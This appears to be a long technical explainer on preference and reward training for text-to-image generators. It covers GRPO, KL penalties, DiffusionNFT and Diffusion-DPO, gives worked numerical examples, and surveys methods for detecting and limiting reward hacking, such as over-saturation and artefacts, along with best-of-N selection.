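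Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.299 and 0.304 give the same advantages, although the differences are ten times smaller and may be only noise in the reward model. Later methods such as Pref-GRPO address this by comparing images in pairs.

Developers usually make several updates from one set of images, and after the first update the generator is no longer the one that made them. For every denoising step, the program therefore calculates the ratio r of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It then maximises

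min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps r within the stated limits. If ε is 0.2, the objective for image 4 rises until the step is 20% more likely than before, and then stays flat. One lucky image can't change the generator too much in a single round.

Flow models need another change, because their usual sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise. There is then no bell curve from which to calculate r. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both add noise during sampling. Liu and colleagues change the velocity v to

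v + (σ²/2t) × (x + (1 − t)v)

and then add fresh noise of strength σ. For the mixture used in flow training, the expression x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the latent. The sampler therefore removes a little extra noise and replaces it with new noise, which in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged.

In the earlier example, one number in the latent was 0.5 and its velocity was −3 at t = 0.5. An ordinary step to t = 0.4 gives 0.5 + (−0.1)(−3) = 0.80. With σ = 0.7, the estimated noise is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so the changed velocity is −3 + 0.49 × (−1) = −3.49. The step now has a mean of 0.85, and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1 ≈ 0.22. Two samples from the same latent will differ, and their probabilities are known.

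Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning, while too much damaged the images until they received no reward. The training images don't have to look finished. The team used 10 denoising steps in training and 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final score.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's object detector as the reward raised its GenEval score from 63% to 95%. The same detector provided both the reward and the score, but other tests suggest that the generator improved more generally. It trained on prompts for two to four objects, and its accuracy on prompts for five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark, its score for positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, although its score for textures fell slightly.

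GRPO still gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage, even if one step fixed the composition and another ruined a hand. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages shortcuts. Its method applies the preference score only to the middle steps. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise and late steps for staying stable. The paper reports 26.7% higher rewards and 8.5% more diversity. However, early steps largely determine the layout, so not scoring them on preference could make poor compositions harder to correct.

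### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Clipping limits each update but not the total change over thousands of updates. A generator trained only on the score can therefore lose variety, or any other quality that the reward model doesn't measure. To prevent this, developers often maximise

average score − β × KL(new generator, starting generator)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The developer chooses the strength β.

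The divergence between the two generators' finished images is too hard to calculate, so Fan and colleagues penalise the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which they proved is at least as large. Both generators sample each step from a normal distribution with the same variance, so each step's penalty is the squared distance between the two means, divided by twice the variance. The step above has a variance of 0.049 and means of 0.85 and 0.90, so its penalty is 0.0025/0.098 = 0.026.

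If the program could calculate the divergence exactly, the best new generator would produce each image with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(R/β)

Take the earlier case in which 60% of people prefer the smiling doctor, so an accurate preference model scores her 0.41 higher. If the starting generator draws both doctors equally often, the share of smiling doctors after training depends on β:

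| Strength β | Smiling doctors |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the generator reproduces the split among the annotators. With a smaller β, it produces what the majority prefers almost every time, even if the majority is narrow. Developers can't normally choose β this way, because group-relative methods divide the scores by their spread, which removes information about the size of the majority.

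The penalty also preserves the starting generator's faults. If that generator almost never draws female doctors, their low starting probability holds their share down even when the reward model scores them higher.

Liu and colleagues trained the same generator with and without the penalty. The table shows the score each version was trained to raise and two scores on other prompts. DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

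| Training reward | Penalty | Training score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correct text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty barely reduced the training scores and prevented most of the damage to quality, but training took longer. For PickScore, the scores in the table were similar with and without the penalty, but without it the generator converged on one style and produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise. The scores don't measure this loss of variety because each rates one image at a time. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

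### DiffusionNFT's positive and negative predictions

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, returned to ordinary flow training and extended it to use bad images as well as good ones. Their method doesn't need the probability of any step. It mixes a finished image with noise, as in the original training, and adjusts the network's velocity prediction according to the image's score.

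The program first converts each score into a weight w between 0 and 1:

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((score − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z is a scaling factor, such as the standard deviation of all scores. If Z is 0.019, the four doctor images get weights of 0.24, 0.5, 0 and 1.

The program keeps an older copy of the generator, which made the images. For a noisy version of an image, v_old is the old copy's predicted velocity, v_new is the prediction of the generator in training, and v is the correct velocity. The program combines the two predictions in two ways:

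v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_new

v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_new

This β is a different setting from the strength of the KL penalty. The loss is

w‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w)‖v⁻ − v‖²

With β = 1, the positive prediction v⁺ equals v_new, and the negative prediction v⁻ is the reflection of v_new across v_old. Suppose v_old is −3 and the correct velocity for this image is −2. For image 4, with a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when v_new is −2, so the generator learns to draw images like it. For image 3, with a weight of 0, the loss is lowest when v⁻ is −2, which requires v_new = −4, so the generator moves away from that image by the same amount. For image 2, the two loss terms balance and v_new stays at −3.

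In general, the loss for one image is lowest at

v_new = v_old + (2w − 1)(v − v_old)/β

A smaller β therefore requires a larger change. Zheng and colleagues found that training was stable with β near 1, and they sometimes used 0.1 for faster progress. When they removed the negative part of the loss, the rewards collapsed almost immediately, so methods that train only on high-scoring images may face the same risk.

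The old copy follows the new generator gradually. Replacing it after every round led to fast early gains and then a collapse, while updating it too slowly wasted time. The old copy limits how much the generator changes per round, but the loss has no term that keeps the generator close to its original version.

DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in direct comparisons. On GenEval, it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Zheng and colleagues report a starting score of 0.24 for DiffusionNFT, which exaggerates the gain because they had switched off guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. With guidance, the generator scores 0.63 before this training.

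Other researchers soon built on the method. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends it to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path, and Ban and colleagues used it to train generators on a combination of preference and rubric rewards.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the generator directly on people's choices between two images, without using a reward model.

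The program adds noise to both images and measures the error E of the generator's velocity prediction for each. It compares these errors with those of a frozen copy of the starting generator:

D = [E_new(winner) − E_new(loser)] − [E_start(winner) − E_start(loser)]

loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^(βD)))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with −βD in place of the difference between two reward scores. An image's implied score depends on how much better the new generator predicts it than the starting one did.

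For example, suppose all four errors start at 1.0 and β is 5, so D is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the winner's error to 0.9 and raises the loser's to 1.1, D is −0.2 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the errors instead rise to 1.1 for the winner and 1.4 for the loser, D is −0.3 and the loss falls further, to 0.20. The loss depends only on D, so it can fall even when the generator gets worse at drawing both images.

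Diffusion-DPO has no reward model whose mistakes the generator could exploit. The annotators' tastes still enter through the preference pairs, and they are harder to examine without a separate scorer to test. In its basic form, the method also learns from a fixed set of images, so nobody judges the new kinds of picture the generator begins to make. Zheng and colleagues add that the method relies on an approximation of how probable each image is.

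### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs from the reward model | Main demand on memory | How the reward model's errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | A ranking | One model at a time | Through the choice of winners, again in each round |
| DDPO, DPOK | Any number | The latents from every step | Through images that score too high by chance |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | A differentiable score | Intermediate results of the generator and reward model | Directly, through the gradient |
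| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Any number | The latents from every step | Through small score gaps that the division enlarges |
| DiffusionNFT | Any number | Finished images and an old copy | Through the weights given to good and bad images |
| Diffusion-DPO | Nothing | A copy of the starting generator | Not at all, unless a reward model labelled the pairs |

The choice of training method often depends on the reward. A developer who wants correct spelling or the right number of objects usually has a program that counts errors, which rules out the gradient methods. A preference model such as PickScore works with every method, and the gradient methods then need far fewer images than the others. How much the generator exploits the reward model's errors also depends on how long training continues and how strong the penalty is.

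### What developers of released generators use

The survey by Wu and colleagues lists DPO, GRPO and learned reward models among the standard parts of current training. Alibaba used both DPO and GRPO to train Qwen-Image in 2025. Its annotators chose the best and worst of several images for each prompt, and the team ran DPO on these pairs at large scale because DPO needs less computation than GRPO. The team then ran a smaller round of GRPO with the added noise and KL penalty from Flow-GRPO. Qwen-Image's GenEval score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after reinforcement learning.

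Before either stage of preference training, Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen-Image on pictures that had to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The model was therefore already less likely to produce the tired doctor in the dim corridor. WeLM-Image's extra weight on aesthetics for portraits reflects a similar choice.

Reward training can improve generators that are already strong. Ban and colleagues, who work at the company behind the Arena leaderboard, trained a preference model on about 5 million of the site's votes and combined it with rubric rewards. Their version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 on Arena, and the original scored 1133. With this 69-point lead, their version should win about 60% of votes between the two. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224, for an expected win rate of 53%. This 20-point gain is only slightly more than the combined margin of error of about 14 points.

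These results come from people's votes, but the reward model had learned from earlier votes on the same site. When the team trained FLUX.2-dev on the reward model's score alone, the score kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall.

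## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Reward hacking is possible because a score only stands in for quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the problem as a gap:

Δ(I, p) = R*(I, p) − R(I, p)

Early in the generator's training, a higher score from the reward model usually comes with an image closer to what developers want. Further training moves the generator towards kinds of image that were rare in the reward model's own training data, where the score can keep rising while the quality falls. Developers have to look for this indirectly, by using other scores and inspecting the images themselves.

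### Warning signs

The main numerical sign of reward hacking is a training score that keeps rising while independent scores stall or fall. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only to raise its CLIP score. After 200 steps, CLIP was up 3.4%, while HPS and another preference score had fallen by less than 0.1%, so the problem was hard to detect at that point. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and the other preference score was down 4.4%.

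Averages can also hide damage, because large gains on some images offset losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that beat the original generator's on every score, and the share that lose on every score. If four scores were independent coin flips, each share would be 1/16, or about 6%. Real scores are correlated, so chance would give somewhat more. With the team's method, 17% of images won on all four scores, so most still did worse on at least one.

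Scores not used in training help detect reward hacking only if they have different weaknesses from the reward model. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward. The reward kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. The published results still show the HPSv2-trained generator beating the original on three similar scorers, PickScore (22.62 against 22.42), ImageReward (1.34 against 1.27) and the aesthetic predictor (6.20 against 6.13). Only tests of content revealed a problem. On UniGenBench, the team's benchmark for prompt following, the overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and the score for drawing in the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2.

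The visible signs of reward hacking depend on the reward. When the same team used UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to score images, the pictures became unnaturally dark instead.

| Visible sign | Reward that produced it | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Over-saturated colour | HPSv2, HPSv3 | Track average saturation during training |
| Unnaturally dark images | UnifiedReward | Track average brightness |
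| Unrequested or garbled text | The Arena reward, described below | Look for text when the prompt asks for none |
| Photorealism where the prompt asks for a drawing | The Arena reward | Compare with the original generator's image |
| Duplicated limbs, distorted or merged objects | HPSv2, an object detector and others | Have people inspect a sample |
| Nearly the same picture from different noise | PickScore without a KL penalty | Generate several images per prompt |

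Using the same prompts and starting noise at every checkpoint makes gradual changes easier to see because the rest of the picture stays similar. The apparent race or gender of the people shown may also change, which requires a separate test.

### Four rewards, one generator

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) compares how different rewards fail on the same model. The researchers used Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They trained it in four runs of about 3,000 steps each and tracked eight scores throughout. The rewards were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO.

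Training with each reward mostly raised that reward's own score and closely related ones. Training with the detector or ORM lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, the automatic measure of image quality. Training with HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but made the objects and their arrangement less accurate, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still over-saturated.

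Training with HPSv2 produced images with vivid backgrounds, while training with the detector and ORM produced plain scenes with easily recognised objects in the middle. All four runs also produced structural faults, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

These faults did not always make the generator worse overall. On WISE, the test of world knowledge, GPT-4o graded the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, rose from 0.278 before training to between 0.329 and 0.379 after the four runs, probably because it started out so weak that even a flawed reward helped it. The clearest decline was in the 7-billion-parameter version trained on HPSv2, whose overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451 and realism score from 0.547 to 0.475.

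### Whether reward models notice visible faults

The team then tested whether the scorers could detect such faults. It collected 202 pairs of images, where both images in a pair were for the same prompt but only one had visible artefacts. A scorer got one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
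|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

Chance could easily produce HPSv2's result. The aesthetic predictor's result is more worrying because it seems to score the flawed images slightly higher, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. The detector usually fails by giving both images the same score, since a bent tennis racket still counts as a tennis racket, but when it did score the images differently, in 59 pairs, it was right 78% of the time.

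For one pair of images, the prompt asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster. HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, while the detector scored both 0.9. Rewarding a generator with either score, or with their sum, would not discourage the flaw.

ArtifactReward is the team's remedy. It consists of an instruction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model whose weights stay unchanged. The first version asked, "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" A program found images for which this gave the wrong answer, used a language model to analyse the errors and rewrite the instruction, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. This took only about 200 labelled images. The score is

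p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

so a probability of 0.6 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes" gives 0.75.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 when training the larger Janus-Pro raised realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661 and the overall score from 0.451 to 0.488. The aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which the team attributes to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o, not people, assigned these grades. ArtifactReward also had an advantage in the pairwise test because the team had tuned its instruction on images of the same kind.

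The judge still got about one pair in five wrong, and a generator could learn to exploit those errors too. The tuned instruction lists irregular lighting as a possible fault. Although it exempts deliberate artistic styles, a judge could still mark down an image of a doctor in a harshly lit corridor.

### When training amplifies noise

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation as well as to errors in the reward model. The division gives images of a doctor that score between 0.299 and 0.304 the same advantages as images whose scores differ ten times as much, an effect the team calls "illusory advantage".

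Suppose the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. In the group with large differences, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.019, and the errors account for about 1% of their variance. In the other group, the standard deviation is 0.0019, so the errors alone could explain all the variation. Training still changes the generator just as strongly in both cases. If the errors slightly favour saturated colour instead of being random, this bias accumulates over many such updates.

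HPSv2 gives the images in a group more similar scores than UnifiedReward does, and the run with HPSv2 failed sooner. That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only two reward models.

Pref-GRPO replaces reward scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group of G, and each image's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1. Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 69.5, while training on UnifiedReward's scores raised it to 63.6. Randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the result only to 67.9. The method needs 28 comparisons for a group of eight images, which increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

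The team also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates without changing the reward model. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, so the form of the reward matters. But the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the remaining improvement came from switching to a model that compares images directly.

Even with win rates, training can follow a ranking that consists of noise. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their normalised advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. Win rates do limit the influence of one unusually high score. In a group of eight, a single image's advantage can reach 2.65 with ordinary scores but only 1.53 with a consistent ranking.

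### The Arena recipe

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues published a recipe that adds detectors for known forms of reward hacking to its preference and rubric rewards. They tested it mainly on FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters.

To build the preference model, the team adapted Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained it on about 5 million votes that Arena's users cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they made small random changes to each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and added faint noise, so that the model would depend less on such surface properties.

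To see whether more votes help, the team trained the generator with earlier checkpoints of this reward model. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the results with the original generator's images on 1,000 prompts. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had been trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. However, each training step of the reward model used about 1,000 votes, so the first checkpoint had received only about ten updates. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more votes from that of longer training.

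The faithfulness reward uses the same kind of yes/no checklist as Arena-T2I Hard. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 training prompts into 182,230 questions, about 18 per prompt, and the reward is the share of questions that a vision-language judge answers with "yes".

**The constraint reward.** Rewarding requested content can make a generator add too much. One prompt described toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness put a solid wooden horse on the table as well, which makes the question "Is there a horse?" easier to answer. The constraint reward therefore uses another 26,213 questions about things that should be absent, such as prominent unrequested objects.

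Many users are happy with additions, though, so a language model first labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. A request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which were 3,140 of the 10,000 prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

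**The veto.** After a first round of training, the team examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems: garbled or unrequested text, and photorealism in place of a requested style such as a storybook illustration. It built a detector for each. The text detector checks only the new image. The photorealism detector compares the new image with one from the original generator, because excessive realism is hard to judge from one picture. Each detector is active only when the problem it detects would conflict with the prompt.

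To combine the rewards, the program first puts each on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 1,152 images. If z_pref is the preference score on this scale, and v is 1 when an active detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise, the corrected score is

z̄_pref = z_pref − v × max(z_pref, 0)

and the total reward is

R = z̄_pref + z_faith + g × z_constr

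where g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others. Take an image for a strict prompt with a preference score of 1.2, a faithfulness score of 0.4 and a constraint score of −0.3. Its total is 1.3. If it contains garbled text, the veto removes the 1.2 and the total falls to 0.1. An image with a preference score of −0.5 keeps that score with or without a veto.

The rule is one-sided because passing a detector adds nothing to an image's reward. If it did, the generator could exploit the detectors too, raising its total reward by becoming very good at satisfying them.

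Using the spread of the whole batch also reduces the problem Wang and colleagues describe. If scores across the batch have a standard deviation of 0.02, the doctor image with 0.304 is 0.15 above its group's mean on the common scale, instead of 1.6. The program then converts the total rewards into the weights that DiffusionNFT uses for training.

### What the parts contribute

The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained version of FLUX.2-dev won against the original, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The team trained two copies of each version that uses a preference reward, one with the team's own preference model and one with PickScore.

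| Rewards used | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Plus constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Plus detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Plus detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
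| Average of the versions with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The version with the veto had a win rate of 63.5%, much better than the 52.6% with an added reward. The version without detectors won 64.2%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so the versions with the veto and without detectors are effectively equal. However, they often failed on different prompts. The version without detectors clearly lost on 204 prompts and the one with the veto on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two versions' trained weights preserved some strengths of each.

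The advantage of Arena's votes over PickScore depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 gave the final version 57.2% with the Arena model and 62.3% with PickScore, while Gemini scored it higher with the Arena model. PickScore, a preference model from 2023, remained useful with the right safeguards, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the rewards are combined.

Public votes are stronger evidence, but they don't establish that the detectors and averaging helped. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena, about 57 of them from training with the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards. The averaging step added the other 12 or so, which is less than the margin of error of about 13 for the final score alone.

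The method also worked on Ideogram-4, but training damaged the generator's ability to draw text, so the team had to add a reward for correct text. The trained version won 26.6% of comparisons with the original when training used only that reward and the preference model, and 55.3% when it also used the faithfulness and constraint rewards.

Ban and colleagues tested only these two generators and ran each experiment with one random seed. No one checked the faithfulness questions by hand. The reported win rates may also be somewhat high, because the team picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts.

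More fundamentally, the detectors catch only problems that someone has already noticed, and the veto only stops images with those problems from benefiting from a high preference score. If every image in a group contains garbled text, the veto does nothing to encourage clean text.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit reward hacking is to stop training before the images get worse. This requires only regular checks, but they need a judge that played no part in training. Early stopping may also yield little improvement. The preference-only version of FLUX.2-dev won 50.7% of comparisons at its best checkpoint, so stopping there avoided the harm but gained almost nothing.

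Different prompts may also need different stopping points. Ba and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score varied by prompt. They argue that training every prompt towards one global target encourages shortcuts where no better image is available. In the loss they criticise, however, the target is a constant and drops out of the gradient, so it can't cause the shortcuts. Their argument makes more sense as a point about stopping, because the training has no way to detect that a prompt has already reached its ceiling.

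One method generates images for each prompt in advance and uses as the prompt's target those that no other image beats on every score. A vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program removes the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons. But because the targets are chosen by reward scores, they can contain any fault that all the reward models fail to detect.

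A related method shortens the generation of each training image rather than the training run. In *PAST*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) stop removing noise once the image looks clean and its content seems to match the prompt. They report up to 66.7% better computational efficiency and argue that skipping the last steps limits over-optimisation. The method still relies on the reward model to judge which images are good.

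### Combining reward models

Combining reward models with different weaknesses should make it harder for a generator to exploit them. Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2 and got a UniGenBench score of 61.8, compared with 58.8 for HPSv2 alone and 61.3 for the original generator. The combination prevented the decline but produced almost no gain, and some over-saturation remained. The artefact test suggests that adding more models has limits because several of them can miss the same distorted hand.

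Other reward models can also serve as a warning instead of a target. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, calculate how suspicious an image's score is:

U = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on other rewards

U is an image's win rate on the training reward minus its average win rate on the other rewards, where the win rate is the share of images in the batch with a lower score. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on two other rewards has U = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. If the other win rates are 85% and 90%, U is only 0.075. The KL penalty for moving away from a reference generator applies only to roughly the 10% of images with the highest U, so the penalty doesn't slow learning on the rest.

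He et al. also periodically replace the reference generator with a recent copy, and give larger rewards to good images that differ from others to preserve variety. They report less reward hacking without slower training. But their two other rewards are ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, and the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 58% of the artefact pairs. Replacing the reference also means that the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original generator, so the model can still drift slowly.

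The extra signal can even come from the generator itself. *Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards* (Kim, 2026) describes a method that adds noise to a finished image and rewards the generator for predicting that noise accurately. When applied after training on an external reward, the method improved text and composition but slightly lowered the external score. However, confidence is not the same as quality, and a generator may well be most confident about ordinary pictures.

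### Flattening the reward

Methods that follow the reward model's gradient can raise the score sharply through tiny changes that don't visibly improve the image. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace the score of an image x with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it. They estimate this with one step against the gradient:

R_flat(x) ≈ R(x − ρ∇R/‖∇R‖)

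where ρ sets the size of the alteration. For a small step, the score falls by about ρ times the length of the gradient. With ρ = 0.01, an image with a score of 0.34 and a gradient of length 8 drops to about 0.26. Another with a score of 0.33 and a gradient of length 1 drops to 0.32 and now ranks higher. The method applies a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights, and the reward model needs no retraining.

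In one run, sharper rewards correlated with lower independent scores (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). This doesn't prove that sharpness caused the decline, since both could change as training continues. Flattening the rewards provides more direct evidence. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 on one set of prompts, while adding flattening raised it to 21.53. With ReFL, which already worked well, flattening raised PickScore only from 21.96 to 22.13. Kim and Sim rely mainly on such scores, and describe their study with 17 human evaluators as too small to be conclusive.

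Flattening is aimed at scores that depend on fragile details. A preference for brightly lit, smiling doctors would remain after flattening, because small changes to the picture leave the smile and the lighting in place.

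## Selecting and steering images at generation time

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the generator's weights. For each request, the system uses the reward model's scores either to choose among finished images or to adjust the noise from which an image is generated. This takes extra computation for every image, but developers can switch reward models without retraining the generator.

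### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling generates N images from different starting noise and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 images scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several images raises quality less than it raises the score. If score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, an image that scores x standard deviations above average is, on average, ρx standard deviations above average in quality. With ρ = 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 images improves quality by an average of 0.88 standard deviations, but on about one prompt in six, the chosen image is still worse than the generator's average.

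| N | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality (ρ = 0.5) | Shift in the output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 3.17 |

A correlation of ρ = 0.5 is realistic. At that level, the scorer picks the better of two images with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 67%. On same-generator pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the agreement rates were 70.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates correspond to correlations of about 0.60 and 0.28, so best-of-16 would gain 1.06 standard deviations with Gemini and 0.50 with Qwen. The real gains may be somewhat larger because the test left out the easy pairs, but they will be smaller if the highest scores come from flaws that the scorer rewards.

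The last column of the table measures how far selection moves the generator's output, using the same KL divergence that developers penalise in training. Suppose an image scores higher than a share u of the images the generator makes for the prompt. It wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by Nu^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected images gives

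log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). It is exact if scores never tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound in general. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases where the exact divergence levels off as N grows.

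Best-of-N sampling multiplies an image's probability by Nu^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the generator's images that score lower, so it can make an image at most N times as likely. If a generator makes a certain kind of distorted image once in 1,000 tries, that kind can make up at most 1.6% of best-of-16 results, however highly the reward model scores it. Training the generator to maximize the reward can raise that share without this limit.

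Selection has much more effect on features that are already common. Suppose the system generates one smiling doctor and one tired doctor of equal quality, and the reward model adds 0.3 standard deviations to the smiling one's score. If scores are normally distributed, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of √2, so the smiling doctor scores higher with probability Φ(0.3/√2), or 58%, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. With eight images of each doctor, the top-scoring image shows the smiling one about 64% of the time.

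### Retrying until a judge accepts

Best-of-N generates all N images even if the first one is fine. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) analyses a method that saves compute by stopping at the first image a judge accepts. If the judge rejects all R attempts, the system returns the one with the highest score.

Let q be the share of the generator's images that are correct, and suppose the judge accepts a share τ₁ of the correct images and τ₀ of the wrong ones. The chance of acceptance on one attempt is s = qτ₁ + (1 − q)τ₀, and the system makes (1 − (1 − s)^R)/s images on average. With many attempts, the odds that the delivered image is correct approach

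q/(1 − q) × τ₁/τ₀

For example, suppose 60% of images are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. With up to five attempts, the system makes 1.7 images on average, and with unlimited attempts 93% of its results are correct. If the judge instead accepts 95% of correct images and 55% of wrong ones, at most 72% of the results are correct, however many attempts the system makes.

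On GenEval, this method raised the accuracy of the generator FLUX.1-schnell from 66.5% to 81.8%, using an average of 2.3 images per prompt. GenPilot, which uses several AI agents to rewrite the prompt, had a reported accuracy of 69.6% with the same generator. The comparison favors retrying because its judge was trained on prompts like GenEval's, but retrying with a general-purpose judge still reached 76.6%.

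Selection works less well when the generator rarely succeeds. If only 1% of its images are correct, 16 attempts include a correct one about 15% of the time. On the harder GenEval 2, Xu and colleagues used the test's own evaluator to choose the best of five images and scored only 48.7. GEMS, a system that also plans and rewrites prompts, had a reported score of 63.5 with the same generator.

### Searching with more computing time

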